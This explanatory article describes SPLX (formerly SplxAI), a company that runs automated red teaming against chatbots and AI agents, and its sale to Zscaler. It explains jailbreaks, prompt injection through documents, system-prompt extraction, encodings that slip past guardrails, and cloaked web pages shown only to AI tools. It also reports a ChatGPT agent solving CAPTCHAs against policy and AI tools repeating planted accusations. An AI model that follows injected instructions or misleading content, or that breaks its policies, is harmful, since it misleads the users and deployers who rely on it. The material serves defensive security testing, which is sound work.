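# SplxAI (SPLX): automated red teaming for LLM applications and agents

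## What is SPLX, and who built it?

SPLX, called SplxAI until July 2025, makes security software for products that run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its main product, Probe, attacks a customer's own chatbots and AI agents and lists the attacks that worked. Attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses is known as red teaming. SPLX automates this with software, usually another language model, that writes the attacks and judges the replies. Two Croatians, Kristian Kamber and Ante Gojsalić, founded the company. The American cloud security company Zscaler bought it in autumn 2025 and now offers the software as part of its own platform.

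The customers are mostly security teams at large companies. In March 2025 SplxAI named four: the professional services firm KPMG, the Croatian telecommunications company Infobip, the AI search startup Glean, and Brand Engagement Network. Sandy Dunn, Brand Engagement Network's former chief information security officer, took the same post at SplxAI that month, according to The Recursive's *Croatian-founded SplxAI Closes €6.5M Seed Round Led by Bulgarian LAUNCHub Ventures*. In a July press release, SPLX (2025) said it had gained five new Fortune 500 customers in a single quarter, without naming them, and quoted a Deloitte partner praising the product.

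### A bank's chatbot

A bank that wants a chatbot on its website might rent a language model from an AI company. The model has no information specific to the bank, so the bank's developers add written instructions, documents about fees and mortgages, a connection to the customer database so that the chatbot can look up a balance, and a guardrail, which is a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of the model while it is in use. The model and these additions together are an LLM application. If the chatbot can also freeze a lost card or move money between accounts, it is an agent, meaning an LLM application that takes actions as well as replying in text.

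The written instructions are called the system prompt, and the model receives them before any user writes to it. The bank's system prompt might tell the model to answer only questions about the bank's products, to give no investment advice, and never to discuss one customer's account with another. Customers normally don't see the system prompt, but the model processes it as ordinary text together with whatever they type. Nothing enforces these instructions the way a database blocks users who lack permission to open a file. The model has learned to give them priority and usually does, and red teaming looks for cases where it doesn't.

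In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who sends a message or series of messages that gets a model to break its own rules. For example, a customer might get a bank's chatbot to explain how to hide income from the tax office by presenting the question as part of a story.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The attacker can type it into the chat or put it in something the model will read. For example, an outsider could send the bank a letter of complaint with a line telling the model to give out a different telephone number for reporting fraud. If the letter ends up among the documents the chatbot searches, a customer who asks weeks later how to report a fraud could get the criminal's number. A model that resists jailbreaks well can still be vulnerable to this, because a telephone number is not the sort of harmful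 content that AI companies train their models to refuse.

People in the trade use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. SiliconANGLE's *SplxAI gets $7M to block prompt injection attacks on AI agents* (2025) used "prompt injection" for almost any manipulation of a chatbot, while SPLX lists the two as separate threats. The distinction matters for defence because a jailbreak comes through the chat window, whereas an injection can come through anything the model reads, including web pages, emails and uploaded files.

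AI companies test their models before releasing them, but the bank should still test its own chatbot because an application can be weaker or stronger than the model inside it. The bare model has no access to balances it could leak or cards it could freeze. If asked which bank pays the best interest on savings, it may correctly name a competitor, which would be a failure in the bank's chatbot. On the other hand, a model that sometimes gives dangerous advice about chemicals may be safe enough behind a guardrail that blocks every subject except banking. Two banks that rent the same model can therefore get quite different test results.

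SPLX built its business on this difference. It says its guardrails can block profanity, off-topic conversation and endorsements of competitors, as well as the usual security threats. Its early publicity had the same mixture. The Recursive's *Croatia’s SplxAI Raises €1.8M to Enhance AI Chatbot Security* reported that in 2024 SplxAI found ethnic bias in an IKEA assistant and, in a demonstration, extracted sensitive data from the chatbot of a "well-funded U.S. enterprise" within minutes. Bias of this kind is mainly a danger to a company's reputation, while the data leak is a security failure, though outsiders cannot check it because the article does not name the enterprise.

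### The founders and their investors

Kamber, the chief executive, came from sales. According to GoGloby's *Meet Kristian Kamber, CEO & Co-Founder at SplxAI*, an interview from after the first funding round, he had worked for a decade in Germany, Dubai and the United States, the last two and a half years at Zscaler, which later bought SplxAI. At SplxAI he handled sales strategy, business development and investors, while Gojsalić was chief technology officer. SiliconANGLE wrote that many of the founding team were former AI red teamers from companies such as Cisco, Zscaler and the cloud security firm Wiz. That description hardly fits Kamber, whose experience was in how large companies buy security products.

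Accounts of the founding year differ. Company statements, CyberScoop's *Zscaler adds more AI to its offerings with Splx acquisition* (2025) and AIN's *Croatian-founded startup SplxAI raises $7M in a seed round* (2025) all give 2023. The Recursive, which covers startups in southeastern Europe, wrote in 2024 that the two had founded the company "earlier this year", and its report on the sale, *From Seed to Exit*, also gives 2024. Kamber told GoGloby that the founders funded themselves for half a year before a Swiss entrepreneur made the first investment. The product came out in August 2024. A start in late 2023, with formal registration some months later, would fit all of this, but that is a guess.

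The company was also both Croatian and American. It developed its product in Croatia, and Kamber thought the sales staff had to be where the customers were. Lider's *Three Croatian IT Companies Sold in Just One Week* (2025) calls it a startup from Split, on the Dalmatian coast. Techzine places it in New York, and the company issued a July 2025 press release from Dover, Delaware. Legally, it was an American corporation, SPLXAI Inc.

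SplxAI raised about $9 million from outside investors in two main rounds, a modest sum for a company that wanted to sell to the largest corporations. Tech.eu's *SplxAI* dates the first round, of €1.8 million (about $2 million), to 10 September 2024. The Polish fund Inovo.vc led it, and South Central Ventures and Runtime Ventures joined, as did two individuals: David Politis, who founded the software company BetterCloud, and Elad Schulman, who had sold his own security company in 2020. Kamber recalled unstructured approaches to funds that did not suit the company, until a first offer of terms made others interested. The second round, of $7 million, followed on 26 March 2025. LAUNCHub Ventures of Bulgaria led it, and its partner Stan Sirakov joined the board. The three earlier funds invested again, alongside two new ones, Rain Capital and DNV Ventures.

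The company claimed to investors and the press that it grew by an average of 127% per quarter between its launch in August 2024 and March 2025, and by 160% in the second quarter of 2025. It gave no monetary amounts for either period. Growth of 127% per quarter is a little more than doubling every three months, which is about the rate of a firm that goes from one small contract at launch to five half a year later. Readers can therefore infer very little about the company's size from these percentages.

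On 30 July 2025, SplxAI changed its name to SPLX and introduced AI Runtime Protection, a set of guardrails for applications already in use. Until then, the company had mainly looked for weaknesses and suggested fixes. With the new product, it also offered to stop attacks as they happened.

### The sale to Zscaler

On 3 November 2025, three months after SPLX took its new name, Zscaler (2025) announced that it had bought the company. Zscaler's main product, the Zero Trust Exchange, is a cloud service that checks each connection between a company's staff and the applications they use. Zscaler said that SPLX would add a way to find all the AI models and tools in a company, automated red teaming with more than 5,000 simulated attacks, help complying with AI rules, and prompt hardening, which means rewriting a system prompt so that the application resists more attacks. Kovacs reported in *Zscaler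 Acquires AI Security Company SPLX* that the terms of the sale were undisclosed.

Zscaler stated in its quarterly report to the American securities regulator that it had acquired all of SPLX's equity on 31 October 2025 for $40.6 million in cash. Certain SPLX employees who moved to Zscaler would also receive restricted shares worth $16.6 million, provided they stayed. The cash was about four and a half times what investors had put in, and the sale came seven months after the second round. It was a small purchase for Zscaler, which had paid $651.4 million in August 2025 for Red Canary, a company that detects and responds to attacks on its customers' systems.

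Zscaler also had to divide the purchase price in its accounts among the things it bought. It first valued SPLX's technology at $13.0 million and its customer relationships at $1.1 million. It recorded most of the rest, $32.2 million, as goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. One quarter later, Zscaler switched from using market data from comparable companies to estimating what it would cost to replace the assets. The total for technology and customer relationships fell from $14.1 million to $3.3 million, all of it for technology, and goodwill rose to $39.2 million. Zscaler attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the benefits it expected from combining the two businesses.

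Replacement cost measures how expensive the software would be to rebuild, and about two years of a small team's work is cheap to rebuild however useful it may be. The figures suggest that Zscaler paid above all for people, and for something new to sell to its existing customers. They also suggest that the growth rates came from a small base. Zscaler no longer listed a separate value for customer relationships, and it judged the revenue from SPLX and Red Canary since their purchase too small to need disclosure.

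The founders' current roles are less clear. In a statement that SPLX (2025) published on the day of the announcement, Kamber promised customers the same product with a larger company behind it. Zscaler's announcement mentions no new title for either founder, and its accounts do not name the employees who are to receive the shares, so these documents do not show whether the two still run the product in 2026.

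On 23 November 2026 CrowdStrike, a security company best known for software that protects individual computers, agreed to buy SPLX's owner, Zscaler, for about $43.9 billion in CrowdStrike stock. CrowdStrike plans to offer Zscaler's "security for AI" on its own platform, presumably including what was once SPLX. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike to buy Zscaler in USD $43.9bn all-stock deal* that the two companies will operate independently until the deal closes.

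### The case for automated testing

SPLX's argument for its product changed little through two rounds of funding and a sale. "With the rapid advancement of LLMs, manual testing is not feasible," Kamber told SiliconANGLE in March 2025. The company also argued that manual assessments cost at least five times as much as its own and are slow enough to delay the release of new agents. SiliconANGLE's article did not include a calculation to support the ratio.

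Suppose the bank's developers reword the chatbot's system prompt in March, add a set of documents in April and connect it to the payment system in May. In June the AI company replaces the model with a newer one. Any of these changes can create a weakness or remove an old one. If a team of people needs three weeks to test the chatbot, part of its report may be out of date when it arrives. Large companies also have many such applications. Granosa (2026), in *Top 7 Requirements for Effective AI Red Teaming* on Zscaler's blog, described customers who had dozens of them in use and little idea of how they fail. Software can repeat the same attacks after every change for little extra money.

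This is a sound argument for repeating tests, and programmers have long checked ordinary software in the same way. But Kamber also insisted that only continuous, automated testing could uncover the most dangerous threats, and Zscaler (2026) now advertises the product as faster and more reliable than manual red teaming. Low cost and high speed don't show that automated testing finds threats people would miss. Showing that would take a trial that compared what people and software found when attacking the same application. A person who notices something odd in how the bank's chatbot handles loan applications can spend an afternoon investigating it. Whether automated attacks would find the same problem depends on how good the attacks are.

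SPLX acknowledged in July 2025 that its automated testing can generate thousands of successful attack paths and variations. A security team still has to decide which problems to fix first, and SPLX introduced another tool, Analyze with AI, to help them do this.

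## How does SPLX test an AI application?

Probe's public user manual now carries Zscaler's name. In it, Zscaler calls the application under test the target. A customer attacks the target in a test run, which consists of one or more probes. Each probe tests for one kind of weakness and consists of test cases, each of which is a single attack attempt. A test case passes if the attack fails.

### Setting up the target

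The bank with the chatbot would first connect it to Probe. Probe can send messages through the application's programming interface or through a channel such as WhatsApp, Slack or Microsoft Teams. It can also connect directly to a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but then the bank would be testing only the model it rents.

The bank then describes the chatbot's purpose and picks one of four types, based on whether the chatbot is public or internal and whether it uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A chatbot that uses RAG searches a set of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model before the model answers. The bank can upload up to 5 MB of those documents for Probe to draw facts from.

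Several other settings affect what the test covers. Probe writes its attacks in English and translates some of them if the customer selects other languages from a list of about 60. If a bank in Croatia left the setting at English, it would learn little from a good result about how its application handles attacks in Croatian. Probe attacks through images, voice messages or uploaded files only if the customer says that the target accepts them. Attacks that take several messages are on by default, but the customer can switch them off.

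The bank can also tell Probe what a blocked message looks like. If its guardrail always replies "message is blocked", the bank enters that sentence, and Probe marks every test case with that reply as passed. The bank can enter a pattern instead of an exact sentence, but this needs more care, because a pattern that accepts any reply beginning with "I'm sorry" would also accept one that apologises and then reveals another customer's balance.

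### Choosing the probes

Zscaler sorts the probes into four categories: security, safety, hallucination and trustworthiness, and business alignment. Business alignment probes check whether an application stays on task, keeps data private and does not promote competitors. Context Leakage, a security probe, tries to get the target to reveal its system prompt. In March 2026, Zscaler added Sycophancy to the hallucination category to check whether the target corrects a user who asks for something impossible or states something false. Customers can also add their own probes.

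SplxAI's *AI Security Docs*, the index to the manual, has no page that lists the probes, so outsiders can't easily tell how many there are. A buyer who wanted to compare Probe's coverage with a competitor's would have to ask SplxAI.

For each probe, the bank fills in details about its business, which Probe uses to make the attacks realistic. The bank also picks a coverage level, from basic to extended, and a risk priority, from low to critical. The default priority depends on the type of target. Each probe costs prepaid credits. The bank can start a run by hand or on a schedule. Zscaler suggests, for example, a daily Context Leakage probe and a monthly full security assessment. Developers can also set their own tools to start a run whenever they change the application.

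### How Probe builds an attack

A language model writes the attacks using predefined instructions and a database of known attacks. Zscaler says it fills the database from LLM hacking contests, open-source data and its own research. Each test case combines a strategy, a "red teamer" and a variation.

The strategy is the way the conversation is organised. SplxAI's *Test Case Parametrization* has four examples:

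- **One Shot with Retry** starts a new conversation for every attempt and carries nothing over from the last one.
- **Multi Shot** also starts a new conversation each time, but the attacking model can see its earlier attempts and adjust. The target has no memory of them.
- **Delayed Attack** stays within one conversation. The attacking model asks ordinary questions first, perhaps about mortgage rates, and attacks later, when the target has built up some context.
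- **Tree of Attack** has the attacking model reason about the weaknesses of its own attacks and improve the next ones. The name suggests that it follows several lines of attack at once, though SplxAI does not spell this out.

The red teamer is the role that the attacking model plays. An "adversarial user" knows common attack techniques. A "basic user" talks to the chatbot as a customer would, without trying to attack it, which can reveal accidental failures. For example, a basic user could discover that a bank's chatbot recommends a rival's savings account to anyone who asks about interest.

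Finally, the variation changes the message before it reaches the target. Probe might translate it, run the words together or put it into an encoding that a person cannot read. According to SplxAI, some changes make an attack more likely to work, and others make it harder for security software to detect. A guardrail that looks for suspicious words may find none in an encoded message, while the model behind it can still decode it.

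A probe that uses all four strategies, both red teamers and three variations (the original wording, a German translation and an encoding) has 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible combinations. A second translation would raise the number to 32. Zscaler does not say that every probe runs every combination. The attacking model can also write many different messages for each combination.

Large totals are therefore easy to reach. For example, about 210 basic ideas in 24 combinations each would produce the "more than 5,000" simulated attacks that Zscaler advertised when it bought SPLX. The company has not said how it counts attacks, so the figure does not show how many different ideas they contain.

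### Judging the replies

Software that Zscaler calls detectors decides whether each attack succeeded. The customer can open any test case to read the whole conversation, with encoded messages decoded, and a short explanation of the verdict. A test case can pass or fail, or it can end in an error if Probe could not communicate properly with the target. The customer can retry test cases that ended in an error without paying again. Because the model writes new attacks each time, a rerun may not repeat the original ones.

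Zscaler does not explain in the manual how the detectors work or how often they are wrong. Some replies are hard to judge. For example, a chatbot asked for its system prompt may invent a plausible one, and a detector without a copy of the real prompt could easily count that as a leak.

When most attacks fail, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of the reported problems false. Suppose 20 attacks succeed in a hypothetical run of 1,000 test cases. If the detectors catch all 20 but also raise a false alarm on 2% of the other 980, they report about 40 problems, and about half of those are false. Someone therefore has to read the reported problems before acting on them.

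Customers can correct a verdict from pass to fail or from fail to pass. They can also mark a failure as an accepted risk, or leave a test case out of the report that Probe generates. Probe keeps the full history, including who changed a result and when. An auditor who receives only the report would not see the test cases that the customer left out.

### How results become a score

Probe turns the results into an overall score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. It also sorts scores into four bands:

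| Score | Risk |
|---|---|
| Below 30 | Critical |
| 30 to 59.9 | High |
| 60 to 79.9 | Medium |
| 80 and above | Low |

The overall score combines the category scores, which depend on the number of failed test cases, their severity and expected probability, and the risk priority of each probe. Zscaler gives no formula, and its manual is inconsistent about whether a higher score means more or less risk. On one page, serious findings "increase" an "Overall Risk Score", while on another a high score means low risk. The first page may be left over from an older version.

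Customers can change the score without touching the application by changing the risk priorities. If the bank's chatbot got 40 for leaks and 90 for staying on topic, its simple average would be 65, a medium risk. If leaks counted three times as much, it would score 52.5, a high risk. Neither weighting is wrong, since a leak is worse in a bank than in a recipe app, but two companies' scores are comparable only if their weights and probes are the same. The score also uses the latest run of each probe, so it can mix results from before and after a change to the application.

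Zscaler avoids part of this problem in its benchmarks by using one fixed set of priorities, the one for public chatbots without RAG. It runs thousands of attacks against models from different companies, testing each model with no system prompt, a basic one and a hardened one. In July 2026 it added ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Customers can use the benchmarks to choose a model.

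### What a pass means

If the detector is right, a failed test case proves that an attack can work. A pass is much weaker evidence that the attack can't work, because language models usually have some randomness in their replies and an attack that fails once may succeed on the next attempt.

If attacks of a certain kind succeed with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they all fail, the highest plausible value of *p*, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

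So if the bank runs 30 attacks and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%. After 300 failed attacks that upper limit falls to 1%, and after 3,000 to 0.1%. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of getting through at least once in 300 attempts, and software can send 300 messages to a chatbot quickly unless the bank limits them.

The rule assumes that the attempts are independent, but Probe's are not. Ten translations of the same message may all fail for the same reason, in which case the bank learns little more from ten than from one. Under Multi Shot and Tree of Attack, later attempts build on earlier ones. So thirty passes are weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

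The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack that Probe ran. If someone later publishes a new technique, the bank's 3,000 passes give no upper bound on how often it would succeed.

### Prompt hardening and guardrails

When a test finds weaknesses, Probe suggests fixes. Some are standard advice that SPLX's red team wrote, and others come from a language model that has analysed the results. Probe can also rewrite the system prompt.

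The bank selects the probes its chatbot did badly on and pastes in its current system prompt. The tool uses the results to write a new version, then highlights and lists the changes. The new prompt might, for example, stress that the chatbot should neither mention nor recommend competitors. The bank's developers copy the new prompt into the application and run the probes again. If some attacks still work, they can repeat the process.

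This takes little work, since nobody has to retrain a model or write new software. However, the second test uses the same kinds of attack that guided the rewriting, so part of any improvement may apply only to those kinds. A chatbot can also score better while becoming less useful. One that refused every question would pass almost all the security tests but be useless to customers, so the bank should also test the new version with ordinary questions.

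Even a hardened system prompt only gives the model instructions, which it may not follow. A guardrail is separate software that can block a message whether or not an attacker has manipulated the model. If someone tricks the bank's chatbot into revealing an account number, an output filter can still stop the reply. But guardrails also make mistakes. If a customer pastes in a suspicious email and asks whether it is fraudulent, a guardrail might block the question because the email looks like an attack.

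The two defences work together, and Probe's results can be used for both. Since November 2025 the platform has included a Policy Generator, which turns the results of selected probes into draft guardrail settings, with rules for inputs and outputs. It supports Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Zscaler's AI Guard. SPLX's AI Runtime Protection is not on the list of supported products, so Zscaler may be moving customers to AI Guard.

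### Agentic Radar

Probe attacks an application from the outside. SPLX also has a free tool, Agentic Radar, that reads an agent's source code. *Introducing Agentic Radar* (SplxAI, 10 March 2025) argues that outside testing is not enough for agents, because testers need to know which tools an agent can use before they can aim their attacks well.

Agentic Radar searches the code for agents, the tools they can call, and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. It maps how these parts connect, matches the tools it finds to lists of known weaknesses, and suggests fixes. According to PyPI's *Agentic Radar*, this analysis runs entirely on the user's computer, so the code stays private. An optional feature that rewrites system prompts may send them to a language model.

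Reading the code can reveal a dangerous design before anyone uses the agent. If the bank built an agent that reads customers' letters and can also transfer money, the map would show both abilities, and the developers could separate them. But the code does not show what the model will do when a letter contains a hidden instruction to make a payment. Milled's newsletter *5 Hidden-Gem AI Security Tools on GitHub Right Now* recommends Agentic Radar for a first check but warns that finding such injections requires testing a running agent.

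Agentic Radar can run live tests too, but only for agents built with OpenAI's framework. It starts the agent, sends it prepared attacks and has a language model decide whether they succeeded. The built-in tests cover prompt injection, leaks of personal data, harmful content and fake news. Developers can add others by writing a message and describing in words what would count as a successful attack. PyPI lists this support for the five frameworks, which are all toolkits for building agents:

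| Framework | Reads code | Rewrites system prompts | Live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CrewAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| AutoGen | Yes | Yes | No |
| LangGraph | Yes | No | No |
| n8n | Yes | No | No |

Agentic Radar seems unlikely to gain more live tests. According to *Is splx-ai/agentic-radar still actively maintained?* (2026), from beam, a website that tracks open-source AI projects, its code was last changed on 27 November 2025, less than four weeks after Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX. In May 2026, beam classed the project as "dying". People can still use Agentic Radar, but agent frameworks change quickly, and a scanner that nobody updates will gradually miss more of what is in the code.

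### The asset inventory

SplxAI announced in April 2025 that it was adding Agentic Radar to its paid platform, and Zscaler says the part of its asset inventory that maps agents builds on the tool. The inventory is meant for companies that don't know how much AI they have. A customer connects its GitHub or GitLab code, and the software looks for models, agents and MCP servers and records where each appears. It can only find what is in that code, so it could easily miss a chatbot that one department rents as a finished service.

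The inventory also raises warnings about models, partly based on their scores in Zscaler's benchmarks. A score below 25 produces a critical warning, a score below 50 a high one and a score below 75 a low one. An unreviewed model gets a medium warning, and one the company has marked as unwanted gets a critical one. Marking a model as approved stops all its warnings, even if its score is below 25, so whoever approves it should first look at the score and at what the model is used for.

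## What did SPLX's published tests find, and how reliable are they?

SPLX's best-known results come from its tests of xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. It published the Grok 4 results five days after that model's release and the GPT-5 results one day after release. In each test, it used Probe to run more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the model with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with one rewritten by its prompt hardening tool. It compared both models with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores are now useful mainly for judging how well SPLX tests models.

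### Grok 4 and GPT-5

Without a system prompt, Grok 4 failed almost everything. According to SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025), it leaked restricted data and obeyed hostile instructions in over 99% of prompt injection attempts. SplxAI then gave it a system prompt for a chatbot in finance, and its scores, out of 100, rose steeply:

| Model | System prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
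|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | None | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | Basic | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4 | Hardened | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

The basic prompt raised Grok 4's security score by about 90 points, and hardening added fewer than 3 more. Hardening made a bigger difference to business alignment, which rose by 12 points. Still, a company could have gotten most of the improvement without SplxAI by writing its own instructions.

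The August results were worse for the newer model. In SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), GPT-5 had a lower overall score than GPT-4o in all three set-ups:

| Model | System prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o | None | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
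| GPT-5 | Hardened | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o | Hardened | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

GPT-5 also scored 100 for hallucination and trustworthiness with either system prompt. SPLX did not publish this score for GPT-4o or for GPT-5 without a system prompt. It called GPT-5 without a system prompt "nearly unusable for enterprise" and showed it complying with a harmful request whose wording the testers had disguised.

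### Inconsistencies in the scores

GPT-4o with no system prompt scored 33.78 for security in July and 81.95 in August. That 48-point rise is larger than the 33-point gap between GPT-4o and Grok 4 in July. GPT-4o's safety score rose by only 2 points and its business alignment score stayed at zero, so a general improvement in the model is unlikely to explain the rise. SPLX may have changed its probes or their weights between the two tests, or someone may have entered a wrong number. SPLX did not comment on the difference.

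The August figure is also odd because adding a basic system prompt lowered GPT-4o's security score from 81.95 to 52.37 but raised GPT-5's from 2.26 to 43.27. Some attacks might fail automatically when a model has no system prompt to leak, but that would have helped GPT-5 as well.

Hardening also lowered GPT-5's overall score from 57 to 55, although its security score rose by 12 points and its business alignment score by 24. Only safety fell, by less than 6. The overall scores are not plain averages of the four categories, which would be 60.87 with the basic prompt and 68.57 with the hardened one. SPLX gave no weights. If the overall score is a weighted average with the same weights for both prompts, safety must account for at least 70% of it, which would be a strange choice for a company that sells security.

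Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. If each category score were a simple pass rate over 250 independent test cases, about a quarter of the total, a score near 50 would have a margin of error of about 6 points, and the difference between two such scores would have a margin of about 9. GPT-5's drop in safety is within that 9-point margin, so hardening may not have made the model less safe. GPT-4o's 48-point change is far outside it. SPLX didn't publish margins of error or repeat runs.

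The table does not support SPLX's summary that hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels". Under the risk bands in Zscaler's current manual, an overall score of 55 means high risk. SPLX was also unclear about the basic prompt it compared with the hardened one, describing it once as a minimal, generic set of safety instructions and elsewhere as OpenAI's own.

The comparison between the two hardened models is more convincing. SPLX says it used the same tests for both, and GPT-5 scored 31 to 46 points lower than GPT-4o in all three categories, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. GPT-5 probably did do worse on those tests with those prompts.

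### Would a hardened prompt resist new attacks?

SplxAI said in the Grok 4 report that its tool rewrites the system prompt and tests it again "until the model resists the original attacks." The final test may have included new wording, but SplxAI did not say that it had held back any kinds of attack for that test. The hardened prompt's scores may therefore not carry over to other kinds of attack.

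In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using attacks that adapt to the defence. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team chose a suitable attack for each one, such as a program that writes a message, measures how close it came to succeeding and uses the result to write a better one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

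Three of the 12 defenses worked by changing the prompt. Two of these make the user's real task more prominent, so that instructions hidden in a document are less likely to distract the model. They let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed set, but more than 95% when an adaptive search generated the attacks. People also broke both defenses in an online competition, where over 500 entrants found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

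The third, RPO, is the closest to SPLX's tool because it automatically adjusts a prompt against a collection of known attacks. Adaptive attacks beat it 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks, but the protection doesn't carry over to others.

They did not test SPLX's prompt hardening, and they deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, so a casual attacker would not have a 98% chance of tricking a bank's chatbot. Some of Probe's own strategies also adapt to the target's replies, so its attacks are not all fixed. Even so, Grok 4's 93.60 is best read as a score against the kinds of attack that shaped the prompt. A fairer test would harden the prompt using one group of probes and score it on another, or have skilled people attack the hardened prompt.

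### OpenAI and Microsoft on GPT-5

OpenAI and Microsoft had described GPT-5's safety much more favorably. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers and experts. Microsoft's red team tested the model for several weeks, using more than 70 specialists and software that held almost a million adversarial conversations. The team concluded that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model and was highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks.

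CyberScoop asked OpenAI about SPLX's findings for its article *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025). A spokesperson said the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject, an academic benchmark for jailbreaks, and was continually improving its safeguards, but did not address SPLX's scores.

Gojsalić, SPLX's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that his team had expected GPT-5 to do better and found it "terrible". He attributed this to commercial priorities, arguing that AI companies compete on coding, mathematics and science because customers want those abilities, and that security matters less to them. He also guessed that OpenAI and Microsoft had run a narrow set of tests with little relevance to industry. That fits Microsoft's work poorly, since it covered 18 areas, including malware, leaks of private information and susceptibility to jailbreaks. However, neither company reported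 testing whether GPT-5 would recommend a customer's competitors.

The two sides may also have tested different models. GPT-5 is a family that includes a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers, and SPLX did not specify which it used. Microsoft's conclusions and most of OpenAI's red teaming concern the reasoning model. On OpenAI's version of StrongReject, the reasoning model avoided unsafe replies at least 99.5% of the time in every category. The fast model did so 93.4% to 97.8% of the time, depending on the category, which is about the same as GPT-4o.

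OpenAI admitted that the fast model had become worse at obeying a system prompt when a user tried to override it, and promised a fix. If SPLX tested that model, the decline could explain part of its result, because a system prompt helps only if the model follows it.

Another possible reason is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can on risky questions, whereas earlier models mostly either answered or refused. For example, GPT-5 might explain the hazards of a dangerous chemical but leave out the recipe. If SPLX's detectors treated anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, they would have marked such answers as failures. Checking this would require the full conversations, and SPLX published only a few examples.

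### Bare models and SPLX's commercial interest

The most dramatic scores in both reports come from models with no system prompt, and few companies would offer customers such a model. SplxAI compared this set-up to hobbyists' scripts and badly configured developer accounts, and the basic prompt to a "standard production chatbot". A bank choosing a model in July 2025 should therefore have given more weight to Grok 4's score of 90.74 with the basic prompt than to its 0.30 without a system prompt.

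A bare model's business alignment score means very little, because the model hasn't been told which company it represents, which subjects to stick to or who the competitors are. It can hardly avoid failing, and all three models scored below 2.

Tests without a system prompt have some use because they show how much a model resists attacks by default, which matters if an attacker makes it ignore its instructions or a developer forgets to write any. SPLX's mistake was to emphasize these tests too much, which suited its business because a company that sells prompt hardening benefits from a low score before and a high one after. SPLX ends both reports by promoting its products, and says in the headline of the Grok 4 report that it "tested and fixed" the model.

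When hardening failed to raise GPT-5's overall score, SPLX used the result to recommend guardrails, which it had started selling nine days earlier. It could have used almost any result to promote one of its products. But it published both the score of 57 without hardening and the 55 with it, which a company inventing its figures would have had no reason to do. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a commercial interest, since both sell access to GPT-5. None of the three companies published enough for an outsider to repeat its tests.

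### Web pages that only AI tools see

SPLX also published demonstrations of attacks on agents. One, *ChatGPT Agent Violates Policy and Solves Image CAPTCHAs* (September 2025), reported that prompts could get a ChatGPT agent to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to distinguish people from software.

A month later, the company built websites that showed AI tools a different page from the one people saw. The Hacker News names the researchers as Ivan Vlahov and Bastien Eymery and describes the trick as a variation on the old practice of showing search engines a special page to improve a site's ranking. The first site belonged to a fictional designer. People saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI tools received a page that accused her of sabotaging products. The tools repeated the accusations as fact.

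SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) also describes a test in which Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, scored five invented candidates for an invented job out of 100. Each candidate's CV was on a separate page. One candidate, Natalie Carter, had a second CV, visible only to AI tools, with grander job titles and more claims of leadership. She came first with 88 points when Atlas read the CVs online, but last with 26 when it read downloaded copies of the versions that people saw. The other four candidates scored the same both times, so the altered CV probably caused the change.

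This single demonstration shows that the trick can work, but not how often. SPLX wrote that it works "reliably" but reported no repeat runs. The experiment also doesn't show that Atlas judged the CVs badly, since a human recruiter who received the inflated CV would probably also have put Carter first. The danger is that a recruiter who checks the page afterwards will find the honest version and won't know why the software ranked Carter first.

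The trick would also be hard to catch with defences against prompt injection, because the altered CV contained false claims but no instructions. OpenAI described new work on protecting Atlas in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), but a model that ignores every hidden command can still base its answers on false claims. SPLX recommended checking what AI tools retrieve against other sources, which would help more with a well-known company than with an unknown job applicant.

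### Zscaler's figures on company systems

After buying SPLX, Zscaler published results from a much larger set of tests, this time on companies' own AI systems. Its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) covers more than 222,000 attacks in at least 25 corporate environments. About 199,000 of the attacks ran without a technical error, whether or not they succeeded.

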